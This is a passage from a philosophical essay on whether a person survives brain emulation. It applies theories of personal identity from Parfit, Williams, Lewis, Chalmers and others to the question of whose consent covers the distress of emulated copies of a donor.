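One reply is the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. The emulation can then be Ana if no living brain is more closely related to her. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends destructive uploading this way. A drawback is that Ana's survival in the computer depends partly on what happened to something outside it. Chalmers prefers to say that a person with two successors survives as both without being identical to either.

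Olson raises a similar difficulty in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. Suppose someone had scanned the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to question about his work, because it would rather not put the man himself through the ordeal. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If running it brings Wittgenstein back, the British society cannot make a mere replica, although there is surely a difference between an original and a copy. The British society's reason for wanting a replica is also morally mistaken, because if it did create somebody else, it would be putting a stranger through the same ordeal, also without consent.

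Olson regards puzzles like this as signs of a deeper problem, since they also arise for teleporters. A defender of the psychological theory might also deny that there is any difference to preserve when only one copy exists.

Chalmers's argument for survival replaces the brain gradually. Tiny machines learn to do what particular neurons do and then take their place, 1% of the brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one of these steps kills the patient. If someone insists that a 1% step could be fatal, Chalmers makes the steps smaller, down to single neurons, which we lose all the time. But if the patient is the same person after each step, the patient is the same person at the end. Chalmers then speeds the process up. A patient who could survive it over years could presumably survive it over hours, with an unbroken stream of consciousness, and then over minutes or seconds.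 At the limit, the machines replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers thinks an opponent's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve identity, as they seem to when a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, and that replacing the whole brain at once skips those stages. He leans towards survival himself, but would hesitate before a destructive scan and would much rather upload gradually.

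*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that scan-and-copy preserves the donor's identity as well as gradual replacement does. Koene founded Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation. The paper assumes that scan-and-copy builds an artificial brain physically identical to the one that gradual replacement would have left in the skull, and it compares both with replacing every neuron at the same instant.

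Instant replacement and scan-and-copy both put new neurons some distance from the old ones, and the obvious difference is how far. A copied brain may end up across the room. In instant replacement, an artificial neuron still can't sit exactly where the old one sat, so its centre is some 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) away. Over billions of neurons, these shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. If people can survive a shift of microns but not of metres, there must be either a precise distance at which they die or a range in which they partly survive. Wiley and Koene find both absurd when the resulting brains are identical atom for atom.

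They treat speed the same way. Replacing a brain over 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means a million a second. They see no reason why any particular rate would be fatal, so they conclude that we should either accept both slow replacement and scan-and-copy or reject both. They recommend accepting both, and compare a person to a song that exists in many recordings. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading could work only if people can have multiple instances in this way. He thinks this conflicts with the leading theories of identity, which treat a mind as a particular thing rather than something that can have many instances, as a book has many copies.

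Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car whose parts are replaced over several years is still the same car, but if a garage discards every part at once and assembles new ones, the owner gets a new car. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. When one thing acts on another, the causation is transeunt. New parts belong to the object only after they have worked in it for a while. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, where a new part becomes established after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97% of the object's parts are established after ten units. The figure falls to 85% at five replacements per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced at once. On this account, a brain that slowly turns into silicon remains the same thing, but a scan ends one brain and starts another.

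Weber admits that this brings back the choice between a sharp cutoff and a grey area, but thinks that we already face it with trees and cars. A bigger limitation is the premise that a person needs the same mental hardware throughout, since anyone who accepts any reliable cause rejects it. Wiley and Koene's argument works against people who favour slow replacement on instinct, but is much weaker against anyone who has a reason to think that the brain must persist.

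Even some psychological theorists have a reason to doubt that the donor survives. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), a chapter on emulation methods, defends a Lockean definition of the self as a fairly autonomous, self-perpetuating substance whose psychological continuity depends mainly on immanent causation, meaning causes within the self. When a scanner reads the brain and a laboratory builds an emulation from the readings, too much of the causation comes from outside. The chapter concludes that no method of this kind preserves identity, whether or not it destroys the brain, and recommends research on replacing the brain in very small steps. Ana therefore can't infer that she will survive just from accepting a psychological theory, because she also needs a view about what must cause the continuity.

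### Two risks and one signature

The theories give different answers about two separate risks, that the scan will kill Ana and that the emulation will suffer.

| Theory | Does the scan kill Ana? | Who would suffer in the emulation? | What does her consent cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, any cause | No | Ana | The scan and the run |
| Psychological, any reliable cause | Not if 70% is reliable enough | Ana, on the same condition | The scan, and the run on that condition |
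| Psychological, normal cause or immanent causation | Yes | A new person | Her death |
| Same brain | Yes | A new person | Her death |
| Animalism | Yes | A new person | Her death |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | Ana or a new person | The scan, and the run only if she survives |

If Ana survives as the emulation, she faces about a 3% chance of severe distress. Otherwise, the scan kills her and someone else faces that 3% chance of distress.

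Consenting to the death is like consenting to assisted suicide, or more precisely to euthanasia, because technicians destroy the brain. Brown accepts that some kinds of uploading would be suicide if identity did not carry over. But the donor's state of mind is usually different. A patient who asks for help to die knows that death will follow and wants it, while Ana probably signs because she expects to wake up. If she has never considered that the scan might kill her, her consent is as doubtful as that of a patient who agrees to a lethal injection believing it is an anaesthetic.

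So the consent form would have to include a warning that, on several serious theories, the procedure is fatal even when it works perfectly. Ana might agree anyway, because she thinks it worth dying a little early so that someone with her memories could climb for another century. Chalmers grants that if he died and an exact twin lived on, the twin's survival might be some consolation. Ana's consent to her own death would be valid, if such consent ever is, but it would not cover anything that happened to the emulation.

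### Emulation as medicine

A laboratory could avoid killing anyone by waiting until the donor has died. Cerullo (2016), who works with the Brain Preservation Foundation, argues in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* that preserving a brain chemically and emulating it later should then count as a life-saving medical procedure. The argument uses a definition of death from cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Under that definition, a person is dead only when nobody could recover the structures that encode memory and personality, even in principle. Doctors once declared death when the heart stopped, but resuscitation made that definition obsolete. Under the cryonics definition, a patient whose brain is safely fixed in resin is not yet dead and can be treated by emulation.

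Under medical ethics, competent patients have the right to choose or refuse treatment, within reasonable limits on resources. Cerullo concludes that only serious harm to society could justify denying them preservation, and he finds no such harm. He thinks preservation will probably be cheap, and that society could delay revivals if it lacked the means to support them. A patient who is never revived is no worse off than without the procedure.

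All this assumes that the emulation will be the patient, which Cerullo acknowledges and leaves to other work to defend. He does cite patients who recovered from deep cold after all electrical activity in their brains had stopped. These cases show that a person can survive such an interruption, but the patients woke up in the same brains, so an animalist or someone who holds the same-brain view can accept the evidence and still reject emulation. Cerullo also expects most people to be convinced once the first human emulation reports being the same person, but a faithful emulation would report that whichever theory in the table were true.

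The claim that the patient has nothing to lose is also true only if the brain stays in storage. A patient who wakes up in severe distress may well be worse off than one who stayed dead. And if the emulation is a new person, treating the procedure as medicine misidentifies the patient, because the dead donor receives no benefit and the new person, who was never ill, bears the side effects.

### When the emulation changes its mind

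If the emulation is Ana, her consent extends to the run, but the emulation can withdraw it. Ana waived a claim when she signed, and the person who waived it can take it back. If the emulation asks to stop, the laboratory cannot use the signed form to justify continuing. Her earlier agreement would carry as little weight as that of a volunteer who wants to leave a drug trial halfway through.

Ana could try to sign away this right by telling the laboratory to ignore anything she says later. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery applies directly, and the operator would have far more power than any slave owner had.

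Withdrawing would also have far worse consequences for her than for the volunteer, because her old brain no longer exists and stopping the run for good would end her life. Her request would be more like that of a patient who asks doctors to switch off a ventilator. Before agreeing, the laboratory would have to offer her alternatives that she could survive, such as an end to the experiments, a change of surroundings or a different operator. If the laboratory pauses the run, it can't ask her whether she wants to resume without restarting her, so it needs her instructions beforehand.

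If the emulation is a new person, it has no earlier consent to withdraw, but it can still refuse. A competent emulation that asks for the experiments to stop should therefore get its way whoever it is. If the emulation is Ana, agreeing to carry on continues the consent she gave before the scan. If it is a new person, its agreement is the first consent from anyone entitled to give it, and it does not cover the time before the laboratory asked.

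## A donor who survives the scan

Now suppose a scanner can read Ana's brain without damaging it. She signs the form, spends an afternoon in the machine and walks home. That night the laboratory starts the emulation, which remembers signing the form and lying down, and expects to walk home. In 20 of her hundred runs, the emulation is in severe distress while Ana is at home, unharmed.

After a destructive scan, only the emulation had a claim to be Ana. If the donor survives, there is also a woman with Ana's brain and body, and we naturally say that she is Ana and the emulation is not. Chalmers adds that the original's possessions and friends also seem to stay with her. The emulation presumably has some rights, but not rights to Ana's possessions and friends. If this reaction is correct, Ana signed an agreement that allowed a laboratory to put somebody else at risk. The main reasons for doubting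 this reaction come from two of Parfit's cases.

### The Branch Line

Parfit's traveller presses the green button again, but a newer machine now records his cells without destroying them. A Replica wakes up on Mars. The traveller, still on Earth, learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. He talks to the Replica, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. The traveller recently tried to console a dying friend with similar thoughts, and now discovers how little they help. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case because the traveller is on a short side branch, while the main line continues from Mars.

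It seems clear that the traveller and his Replica are two people, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Parfit thinks the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though it is natural to conclude that they are almost as bad as ordinary death. He compares them to the effect of a sleeping pill he has actually taken. The pill erases his memory of the last half-hour or so before sleep, so he can pass on what he thinks in that time only by writing it down. He once found a letter from himself under his razor, about a decision he had no memory of making. Few people would regard losing that half-hour as a kind of death.

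Parfit also cites Robert Nozick's argument that a brief overlap between two lives cannot matter much, but Parfit accepts that a long overlap does matter. If a dying man's Replica had already lived its own life for forty years, his relation to it would be better than nothing but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival".

Ana and her emulation may well both live for forty years after the scan, so once she is home, its life is a poor substitute for hers. But she consents before the scan, when both lives are still ahead of her and have not yet diverged.

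### The fission argument

Parfit's argument about that earlier moment involves surgery instead of a scanner. He imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. He also assumes that each half of his brain can do everything the whole can. The argument then runs as follows:

1. He would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
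2. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. Suppose the surgeons instead put one half into each brother. Two people wake up with his memories and character, and each believes he is Parfit.
4. His relation to each of them contains everything that would have made that person him if the other half had been destroyed.
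5. He cannot be identical with both, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. So he is identical with neither.
6. But a relation good enough for survival cannot become as bad as death just because it holds twice.
7. So identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is the relation he has to both.

Parfit considers several ways of resisting step 5. One is to say that the two are a single person with two bodies, as Rothblatt says of an original and a mindclone. But if they forgot each other's faces and played tennis years later, we would have to say that one person was unknowingly playing against himself. Another is to say that together they make up the original, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. But if one killed the other in a duel, it would be hard to say how many people were left. Parfit thinks the question of which one he would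 be is empty, like the question of whether the restarted club is the same club.

Parfit sums up his view in the formula PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness and continuity, and U is the fact that R holds with only one future person. Since U depends only on whether somebody else exists, he thinks it can add little to the value of R. On this view, regarding division as death is like regarding a drug that would double your remaining years as fatal.

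Ana's case is less symmetrical, because each brother gets half of Parfit's brain, whereas Ana keeps all of hers and the emulation gets none. Anyone who thinks the brain itself must continue will therefore reject step 4 for the emulation. The argument applies to Ana only on the wider psychological view, which allows a scan to preserve continuity. On that view, before the scan Ana is related by R both to the woman who will walk home and to a faithful emulation.

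### When the emulation is a new person

Under the psychological theory's non-branching rule, a later person is Ana only if nobody else is continuous with her. The emulation therefore isn't Ana, because the woman at home is also continuous with her. But if any reliable cause of continuity is enough, the woman at home isn't Ana either, because the emulation is continuous with Ana too. Ana would then have stopped existing when a technician across town started a computer, and her consent would cover neither successor. Requiring continuity to have its normal cause avoids this result. The emulation is then not continuous with Ana in the right way, so it doesn't prevent the woman at home from being Ana.

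Parfit gives a similar example in which a Replica wakes up on Mars and, according to the rule, is the traveller. Scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, later use the same record to make another Replica. Under the rule, the traveller ceases to exist at that moment, and a new person takes over his brain and body on Mars without anyone there noticing. Bernard Williams thought this absurd. He held that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and that it cannot depend on a trivial fact. Parfit replies that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both requirements, and he takes this as further evidence that identity is not what matters.

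Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives a more sensible answer about the woman at home. She is Ana, because she has Ana's brain as well as her psychology. The emulation is a new person, so Ana's consent does not justify its distress in any of the 20 bad runs.

However, suppose a bus kills Ana on her way home, before the laboratory has started the emulation. The emulation is now her closest continuer, and may be close enough to be her. If it is, her signature covers a run that it would not have covered if she had lived. Everything in the laboratory and everything the emulation will go through are the same either way. It is hard to believe that the laboratory's right to run the emulation could depend on whether Ana survived the trip home.

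### Two people in one chair

David Lewis, an American philosopher, wanted to keep the commonsense belief that identity matters while agreeing with Parfit that R matters. His paper *Survival and Identity* treats a person as a series of brief stages joined by R. Each stage is a physical thing that thinks and talks while it lasts. When someone divides, two people have shared all their stages up to that point, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

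On this theory, two people, Home Ana and Lab Ana, were sitting in the chair when Ana signed the form. For everyday purposes we count them as one until the scan, because nothing distinguishes them before then. So Lab Ana, who will suffer if the run goes badly, also signed the form.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that Lewis's account does not save the commonsense belief. If Home Ana dies soon after the scan, her wish to survive is unfulfilled, even though Lab Ana lives on. Parfit also thought Lewis's way of counting was strange, because the woman in the chair is just like any other single person and Lewis counts her as two only because of what happens later. He compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. On Lewis's count, the number of people who signed on Monday depends on whether a technician starts a computer on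 Tuesday.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that Home Ana could not have had the wish Parfit gives her. The shared stage thinks for both women, so it cannot want one thing for Home Ana and something else for Lab Ana. They can only have a plural wish, which may be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thinks the ordinary wish to survive is mainly the weak one. He cites an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a clinic regularly records your mind and plays the latest recording into a new body if you die in an accident. If that would satisfy you, your wish is mainly weak.

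This reply creates a problem for consent. A weak agreement that at least one of us will take the risk does not show that Lab Ana accepted it for herself. The form would have to say that there may be two of us and that each of us accepts whatever happens to her. Lewis thinks that if people don't know they are about to divide, the word "me" in their shared thought refers to neither of them, because it presupposes that there is only one. So if Ana signed an ordinary form in the singular, believing the emulation would be a mere copy, it is doubtful that Lab Ana agreed to anything.

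Even if the form is in the plural, Lab Ana could not have refused separately. This might not seem to matter, because nobody overruled her. The form could not have been signed without her, and if it had been refused at the shared stage, she would have refused too. In that sense she had as much control as any single signer.

But consent protects people by letting them weigh a risk against their own interests. Lab Ana could not do this, because every thought she had about the risk before the scan was also Home Ana's. If both women faced the same risk, shared consent could bind them both, since a reasonable decision for one would be reasonable for the other. Shared consent is much less convincing when their interests conflict, just as it would be if two people with opposed interests shared a lawyer who could not think about either client separately. Here, Lab Ana has a one in five chance of waking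 up in distress as an emulation, while Home Ana has no chance of it.

A defender of Lewis could say that the two women had separate but exactly similar streams of thought before the scan, so each signed separately. Lab Ana would then have her own signature, but she still couldn't have considered her own fate, because her thoughts had to match Home Ana's.

### Both of them Ana

Cerullo, who defended brain preservation as medicine, also proposed a theory of "branching identity" in *Minds and Machines* in 2015. He holds that a person's consciousness continues wherever their psychological structure does, even in two places at once. On this theory, the woman at home and the emulation are both continuations of Ana, so both can say they accepted the risk.

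*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* argues that branching is a better model even if Ana stays awake during the scan. Many people think branching can't be right in that case, because her stream of consciousness seems to stay with her body while the emulation starts a new one. The emulation would certainly not notice a new beginning, since its last memory of the scanner would lead into its first moment in the laboratory as smoothly as Ana's leads into getting up. But a new person who had inherited Ana's memories would experience the same thing.

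The theory also has a logical problem. If the woman at home and the emulation are both identical with Ana, they are identical with each other, even though one may be calm while the other is terrified. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* allows branching by distinguishing types from tokens, just as "the" is one word that appears many times on a page. Like the idea that a person is a pattern, this doesn't settle whose consent is needed when only one token is in pain. If Cerullo's "continues" means something weaker than numerical identity, his theory is close to Parfit's.

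*Asymmetric Personal Identity* considers the stranger possibility that a later person was an earlier one, although the earlier one will not be the later one. In its example, Mitty lives a dull suburban life by day and fights crime at night, and his daytime self doesn't know it. At night he can truly say that he was in the suburbs earlier, but if he said by day that he would fight crime that evening, it would be false.

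If this is coherent, the emulation could correctly say "I signed the form", and Ana could correctly say beforehand "I will not be the emulation". Her consent would still not cover running the emulation, because she could waive only claims about what would happen to her.

### Concern and authority

On Parfit's view, Ana has about as much reason before the scan to care about a faithful emulation as about her own future. This doesn't necessarily mean that she can consent on its behalf.

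The ethics of punishment offers some support for this. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, imagines a society where people can divide whenever they like and do not mind ceasing to exist that way. If only the original criminal could deserve punishment, criminals could escape it by dividing, so such a society would probably have to hold their successors responsible. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, asks what happens to deserved punishment when a wrongdoer divides. If successors can inherit guilt, perhaps they can also inherit a donor's agreement.

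But being responsible for what an earlier person did to others is different from having given up one's own protection. People also do not gain the authority to accept risks for someone by caring about them. Even parents have only limited authority to accept risks for their children.

Parfit describes how plans made before a division could fail. A man who is about to divide can form "quasi-intentions" for his successors, for example that one will roam the world while the other stays at home. Both will wake up with these plans and carry them out unless they change their minds. But if he is torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, and gives the duty to one successor and the desire to the other, the one with the duty will feel the same temptation. Parfit asks why that successor should be the one to do the duty.

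Ana could plan in the same way for the emulation to do the experiments while she goes climbing. The emulation would wake up with that plan, but it would want to go climbing too. Her signature is good evidence of what a faithful emulation would be willing to do, since the emulation starts out with her values and courage. But she signed knowing that she would also get to go home, which the emulation won't.

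### One is paid and the other suffers

Suppose the laboratory pays Ana for a year of stressful experiments on her emulation, and the money goes to the surviving donor. If one person did the work and received the pay, this would be an ordinary hard job. Before the scan, Ana might decide that the exchange is worth it overall, because in one future she will have a bad year and in the other she will be richer.

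Accepting pain is normally prudent because the same person benefits later. A patient goes to the dentist on Monday so that she can eat comfortably on Tuesday. The emulation bears the pain without getting the benefit. On Parfit's view, Ana can count both futures when deciding what she has reason to want, but the money still goes to only one of them.

Ross (2014), in *Divided We Fall*, shows that prudence can go badly wrong here. In Noonan's account of the argument, Clive has known only pain and must choose between two operations. One replaces half of his brain with a duplicate and leaves a single successor, who faces ten years of torture. The other divides him into Lefty, who faces ten years, and Righty, who faces nine. Clive has no good reason to choose the division, because it only adds another miserable life.

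Ross then supposes that a coin toss decides which successor gets nine years of torture and which gets ten, so each has an expected nine and a half. If Clive wants to minimise his own expected torture, he should apparently choose the division, even though it increases the total amount of torture by nine years.

Noonan defends Lewis's theory against this argument. On that theory, if Clive divides, there were two people all along. Before the operation, they can think only that one of them will get ten years and the other nine. Neither can ask "will it be me?", so neither has an expectation of nine and a half years to compare with ten. Ross also argues that replacing identity with R, as Parfit does, has counterintuitive consequences of its own, and Noonan doesn't dispute that.

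The same averaging would make Ana's process look safer than it is. If 100 donors had non-destructive scans, all of them would go home unharmed, but 20 of the 100 emulations would be in severe distress. The average risk across all 200 would be 10%, so a laboratory could advertise half the risk of a destructive scan, even though each emulation would still face a 20% risk.

Noonan's defence also implies that the laboratory can't use the non-identity problem to excuse itself. On Lewis's theory, what would have happened to someone if things had gone differently depends on their counterpart, the person who corresponds to them in that other situation. Noonan argues that if the surgeons had kept only one half of the brain, the single survivor would have been a counterpart of both Lefty and Righty. By the same reasoning, if the laboratory had refused to scan Ana, the one woman who went home would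 have been a counterpart of both Home Ana and Lab Ana. A distressed emulation could therefore truly say that it would have gone home without the scan, so the laboratory has made it worse off in the ordinary sense.

Someone might still defend the unequal split by arguing that ordinary prudence also sacrifices one being for another. If a person is a series of stages, there are also many shorter series, which Mark Johnston calls "personites". One is made up of Ana's stages up to midnight tonight. This personite has all the thoughts and feelings that Ana has today. If she goes to the dentist this afternoon, it feels the pain but does not last long enough to benefit.

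According to *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?*, Johnston and Olson both think this has bizarre moral consequences. Studying a difficult language before a trip would become questionable, and a child might be right to complain that homework is unfair. The argument depends on the assumption that a sentient being cannot lose its moral standing because of its relation to another, even if it is part of the other. If we accept that assumption and still think going to the dentist is fine, we seem to be saying that one being may suffer for another's benefit when they share enough of their past. The laboratory could use the same reasoning to justify letting the emulation suffer for the donor's benefit.

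Johnston thinks that accepting personites would be disastrous for morality. He argues that only people who reject naturalism, and so allow for something like a soul, can avoid accepting them. The essay replies that naturalists can avoid it too, if they hold that a person is wholly present at each moment rather than made up of stages. Its example is a community that talks about London's Grote Professor of philosophy as a single being who was Canadian from 1988 to 1998 and did not exist from 1982 to 1988. Such talk could be useful, but it would not show that an extra thinker occupied the chair alongside each professor.

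Lewis's followers can't give this reply, because they do think that persons are made up of stages. They also can't explain why the visit is permissible by appealing to shared consent. The personite may have shared in Ana's decision to go to the dentist and so consented, but another personite begins after she has booked the appointment and ends before her tooth stops hurting, so it had no part in the decision.

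Whatever makes it permissible, the emulation's situation is different. At any moment, a personite says and wants only what Ana also says and wants, so nobody could negotiate with it separately. But the emulation can ask for the experiments to stop while Ana wants them to continue. The laboratory could also stop hurting it, and Ana would lose only the money.

### Ten emulations from one scan

The laboratory might run ten emulations at once, each with a one-in-five chance of severe distress. On average, two would be in severe distress. If faults arise independently in each run, there is an 89% chance that at least one emulation will be. If the faults come from the scan, which all ten share, there is a 20% chance that all ten will be in severe distress and an 80% chance that none will. Telling Ana only that the chance is one in five would not prepare her for either possibility.

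| Account | Who suffers in a distressed run? | Did that person sign? | If the laboratory runs ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-branching rule, any reliable cause | A new person | No | Ten new people, and the woman at home is not Ana either |
| Non-branching rule, normal cause | A new person | No | Ten new people, with Ana at home |
| Closest continuer | A new person, unless Ana dies before the run | No, with the same exception | Ten new people, and none is closest even if Ana has died |
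| Lewis | Lab Ana | Yes, but only jointly with Home Ana | Eleven people signed |
| Branching identity | A continuation of Ana | Yes, if continuing Ana is enough | Eleven continuations of Ana |
| Parfit | Someone Ana had reason to care about as she does about herself | The answer has little importance in itself | Ten such people, besides the woman at home |

The last three rows apply clearly to only 2 of Ana's 20 distressed runs. In the other 18, the emulation is much less like her, so its connection to her is weaker.

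Even where they do apply, Ana's agreement to one run does not extend to ten. If Parfit is right that uniqueness matters little, she has reason to care about each emulation about as much as if it were the only one. A prudent donor would then worry more about ten runs, with two expected cases of severe distress and an 89% chance of at least one, than about a single run with a one-in-five risk. She could reasonably accept the single run and refuse the ten.

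On Lewis's theory, the number of people who signed also depends on whether the laboratory keeps the scan and runs it again. If it runs one more emulation twenty years later, then twelve people signed the original form, though nobody could have known that at the time. Asking Ana for permission again before the new run would not help, because the new emulation shares her life only up to the scan and would have no part in anything she signed afterwards.

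## Emulations that come out unlike their donor

A faithful emulation has the best claim to be Ana and is unlikely to suffer. Of her hundred runs, 20 end in severe distress, and 18 of those 20 produce altered emulations. So 90% of the distressed emulations have the weakest claim to be Ana.

If distress had nothing to do with alteration, we would expect only 6 of the 20 to be altered, because 30% of all the emulations are. Distress and alteration plausibly go together because one error can cause both. The same network of synapses stores memories and limits fear and pain. In the virtual fly, software misidentified the transmitter of two cells, which helped leave a whole region of the model overactive. A similar mistake in a human model might cause constant panic and also disrupt that region's other functions.

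Suppose the scan is destructive and that continuity with any cause is enough for survival, so that Ana lives on as a faithful emulation. Her prospects then depend on whether an altered emulation would be her too:

| Outcome | Runs in 100 if altered emulations are Ana | Runs in 100 if they are new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives on without severe distress | 80 | 68 |
| Ana lives on in severe distress | 20 | 2 |
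| Ana dies, and a new person is not in severe distress | 0 | 12 |
| Ana dies, and a new person is in severe distress | 0 | 18 |

If altered emulations are new people, Ana's own risk of severe distress is 2%, but she has a 30% chance of dying. She would have been badly misinformed if her consent form had put her risk of distress at 20%. Her consent would also cover the distress in only 2 runs, not in the other 18, where a new person suffers it.

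Perhaps only some altered emulations are Ana. If a fraction *q* of the 18 distressed ones are still Ana, her own risk of severe distress is (2 + 18*q*)%. For example, it is 11% if half of them are.

### When pain leaves the person intact

The 90% figure counts any marked difference in feeling as an alteration, including severe distress itself. Some of the 18 might remember everything Ana remembered and want everything she wanted, but be in constant pain. In human patients, a small stroke in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, can cause lasting burning pain while leaving memory and personality much as before, and nobody doubts that it is the same patient. If 6 of the 18 were like this, only 12 of the 20 distressed emulations, or 60%, would have a weak claim to be Ana. A laboratory would therefore need to measure memory and character separately from distress.

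The link also fails when other people cause the harm. An operator can mistreat a faithful emulation, and Chomanski stresses that such an emulation has little protection against whoever controls its hardware. Suppose an operator mistreats half of the 80 emulations that would otherwise have been free of severe distress, regardless of which are faithful. That adds 34 faithful emulations and 6 altered ones to the original 20 in distress. Of these 60, 24 (40%) are altered, so most of the distressed emulations are those with the best claim to be Ana.

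Attempts to prevent pain can also make an emulation less like its donor. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. An emulation of Ana without a pain system would be spared some distress, but a climber who can't feel cold or injury is quite unlike her in that respect. Bradley and Saad add that disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably harm it by impairing how it functions.

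### Fear of a pain you won't understand

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives a strong reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that the emulation's pain might not be Ana's if her memory and character were lost. In his example, a captor tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you will have forgotten this warning by then, which is no comfort, because people can be tortured without warning. He then says that you will have lost all your memories, and finally that you will have false ones copied from another person's brain. Williams thinks you would still fear the torture, and would now dread going mad as well.

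He explains the fear by the principle that you can still feel pain tomorrow whatever state your mind is in, unless that state itself rules pain out, as unconsciousness does. Other evils depend more on character. Someone who is terrified of heights has less reason to dread being put on top of a mountain if the phobia will be cured first. So if the emulation's distress were Ana's misery at being kept indoors, a change of character might remove it, but the emulation could still feel physical pain whatever its character.

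Williams then describes six cases, each of which ends with the torture of a man called A:

1. A loses his memory.
2. His character changes too.
3. He acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B is left as he was.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

It is hard to say at which step A should stop being afraid. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to B, though it might look like an exchange of bodies.

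Williams also describes the exchange in a way that supports the opposite conclusion. Before it takes place, A and B each choose, selfishly, which of the two resulting people should get $100,000 and which should be tortured. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, but the experimenter does the reverse. The person with B's body will remember making that choice and complain that he didn't get what he asked for. This suggests that A moved into B's body and had chosen wisely. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan 2021) examines Williams's claim that imagining the case from the inside supports a bodily theory of identity, while imagining it from the outside supports a psychological one. Williams ended up unsure which choice would be wise.

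The argument doesn't show that an altered emulation is Ana. In all six cases, A's living brain is still there to feel the pain, whereas a destructive scan leaves no brain. If the cases show that a person exists only where their brain does, then the faithful emulations are not Ana either, and all 20 cases of distress happen to someone else.

Williams's reasoning matters more once an emulation is running. Suppose a faithful emulation learns on Monday that its model is drifting, so that it will lose Ana's memories by Friday and be in agony on Saturday. It would surely be afraid, and the operator could not reassure it by promising to erase the memories sooner. If Monday's emulation is Ana, Saturday's pain seems to be hers too. An emulation that had the same faults from when it first woke up would have a much weaker claim to be Ana, even if the two were exactly alike on Saturday. Anyone who thinks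 that only a brain can carry a person will reject this extension of Williams's argument from a brain to a running program.

### From Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit thought Williams's argument proved too much. He first extended it into a long series of cases in which a surgeon flips more and more switches in Parfit's brain. Each switch replaces a few of his memories with Napoleon's, or makes his character a little more like Napoleon's. No single switch seems able to end his life, so apparently he would survive all of them. But similar reasoning supports the opposite theory. Swapping slightly more of his cells for exact duplicates, as in Chalmers's gradual replacement, never seems fatal, so he would apparently survive the loss of his whole brain as long as his psychology continued.

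Derek Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a series of imagined cases that combine physical and psychological change. In the first, nothing happens to him. In the next, scientists replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with a few of Greta Garbo's memories and a liking for acting. In later cases, less of him remains and the resulting person is more like Garbo at thirty. In the last, the scientists destroy him completely and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

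The person at the far end is clearly not Parfit, so he can't survive in every case. Parfit finds it much more plausible that in the middle of the spectrum the question "Would that be me?" has no answer than that there is a sharp line where replacing a few more cells would kill him. If it has no answer, we could know how much of his brain and psychology remains, and there would be nothing else to find out. If there were a sharp line, the people on either side of it would be almost exactly alike, and no experiment could find it. At some point a patient would wake up and deny being Parfit, but patients in this position have no special insight into who they are.

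This argument is partly aimed at people who think identity is a further fact. Parfit allows that our psychology could have depended on something like a soul, which continued either completely or not at all. Experiments of this kind might then have shown that the patients were entirely like Parfit up to some point and then suddenly entirely unlike him. He thinks the evidence is against this, since psychology depends on the brain and connectedness can hold to any degree.

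No emulation of Ana contains any of her cells, so the physical change is complete in every run and only the psychological likeness varies. Some altered emulations might lack a few years of her memories, while others might have almost nothing of her psychology. The laboratory has to choose how alike an emulation must be to count as faithful rather than altered. If it raised that threshold, some emulations it had classed as faithful would count as altered, although nothing about them had changed.

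Parfit says we can draw such a line if we like tidy definitions, but an arbitrary line cannot have any rational or moral importance in itself. The same is true of his own definition of strong connectedness, which requires at least half the usual number of direct links. It would be absurd to let a laboratory expose an emulation to agony because it had 51% of the links, but forbid this if it had 49%.

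Williams anticipated the reply that some cases are borderline and thought it made the puzzle worse. If you hear that one of five people will be hurt, you can be somewhat afraid, because the victim will turn out to be either you or someone else. If there is no fact about whether the victim is you, you will never turn out to be the victim or not to be. You can't expect to be half in pain, either. Courts may settle by convention who owns property after a confusing series of changes, but nobody has less reason to fear being hurt because others have decided to call the victim by a different name. Parfit agrees that it is very hard to believe such a question could be empty, but he thinks the alternatives are harder to believe.

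Even if Parfit is right, consent raises a further problem. The emulation's pain is definite even when its identity is not. If there is no fact about whether the emulation is Ana, there is also no fact about whether the sufferer agreed to the risk. The laboratory needs permission to impose that risk, and Ana's signature is not enough when she may not be the one in pain. In these middle cases, the laboratory would have to meet the standards for creating a new person.

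### What to do with the failures

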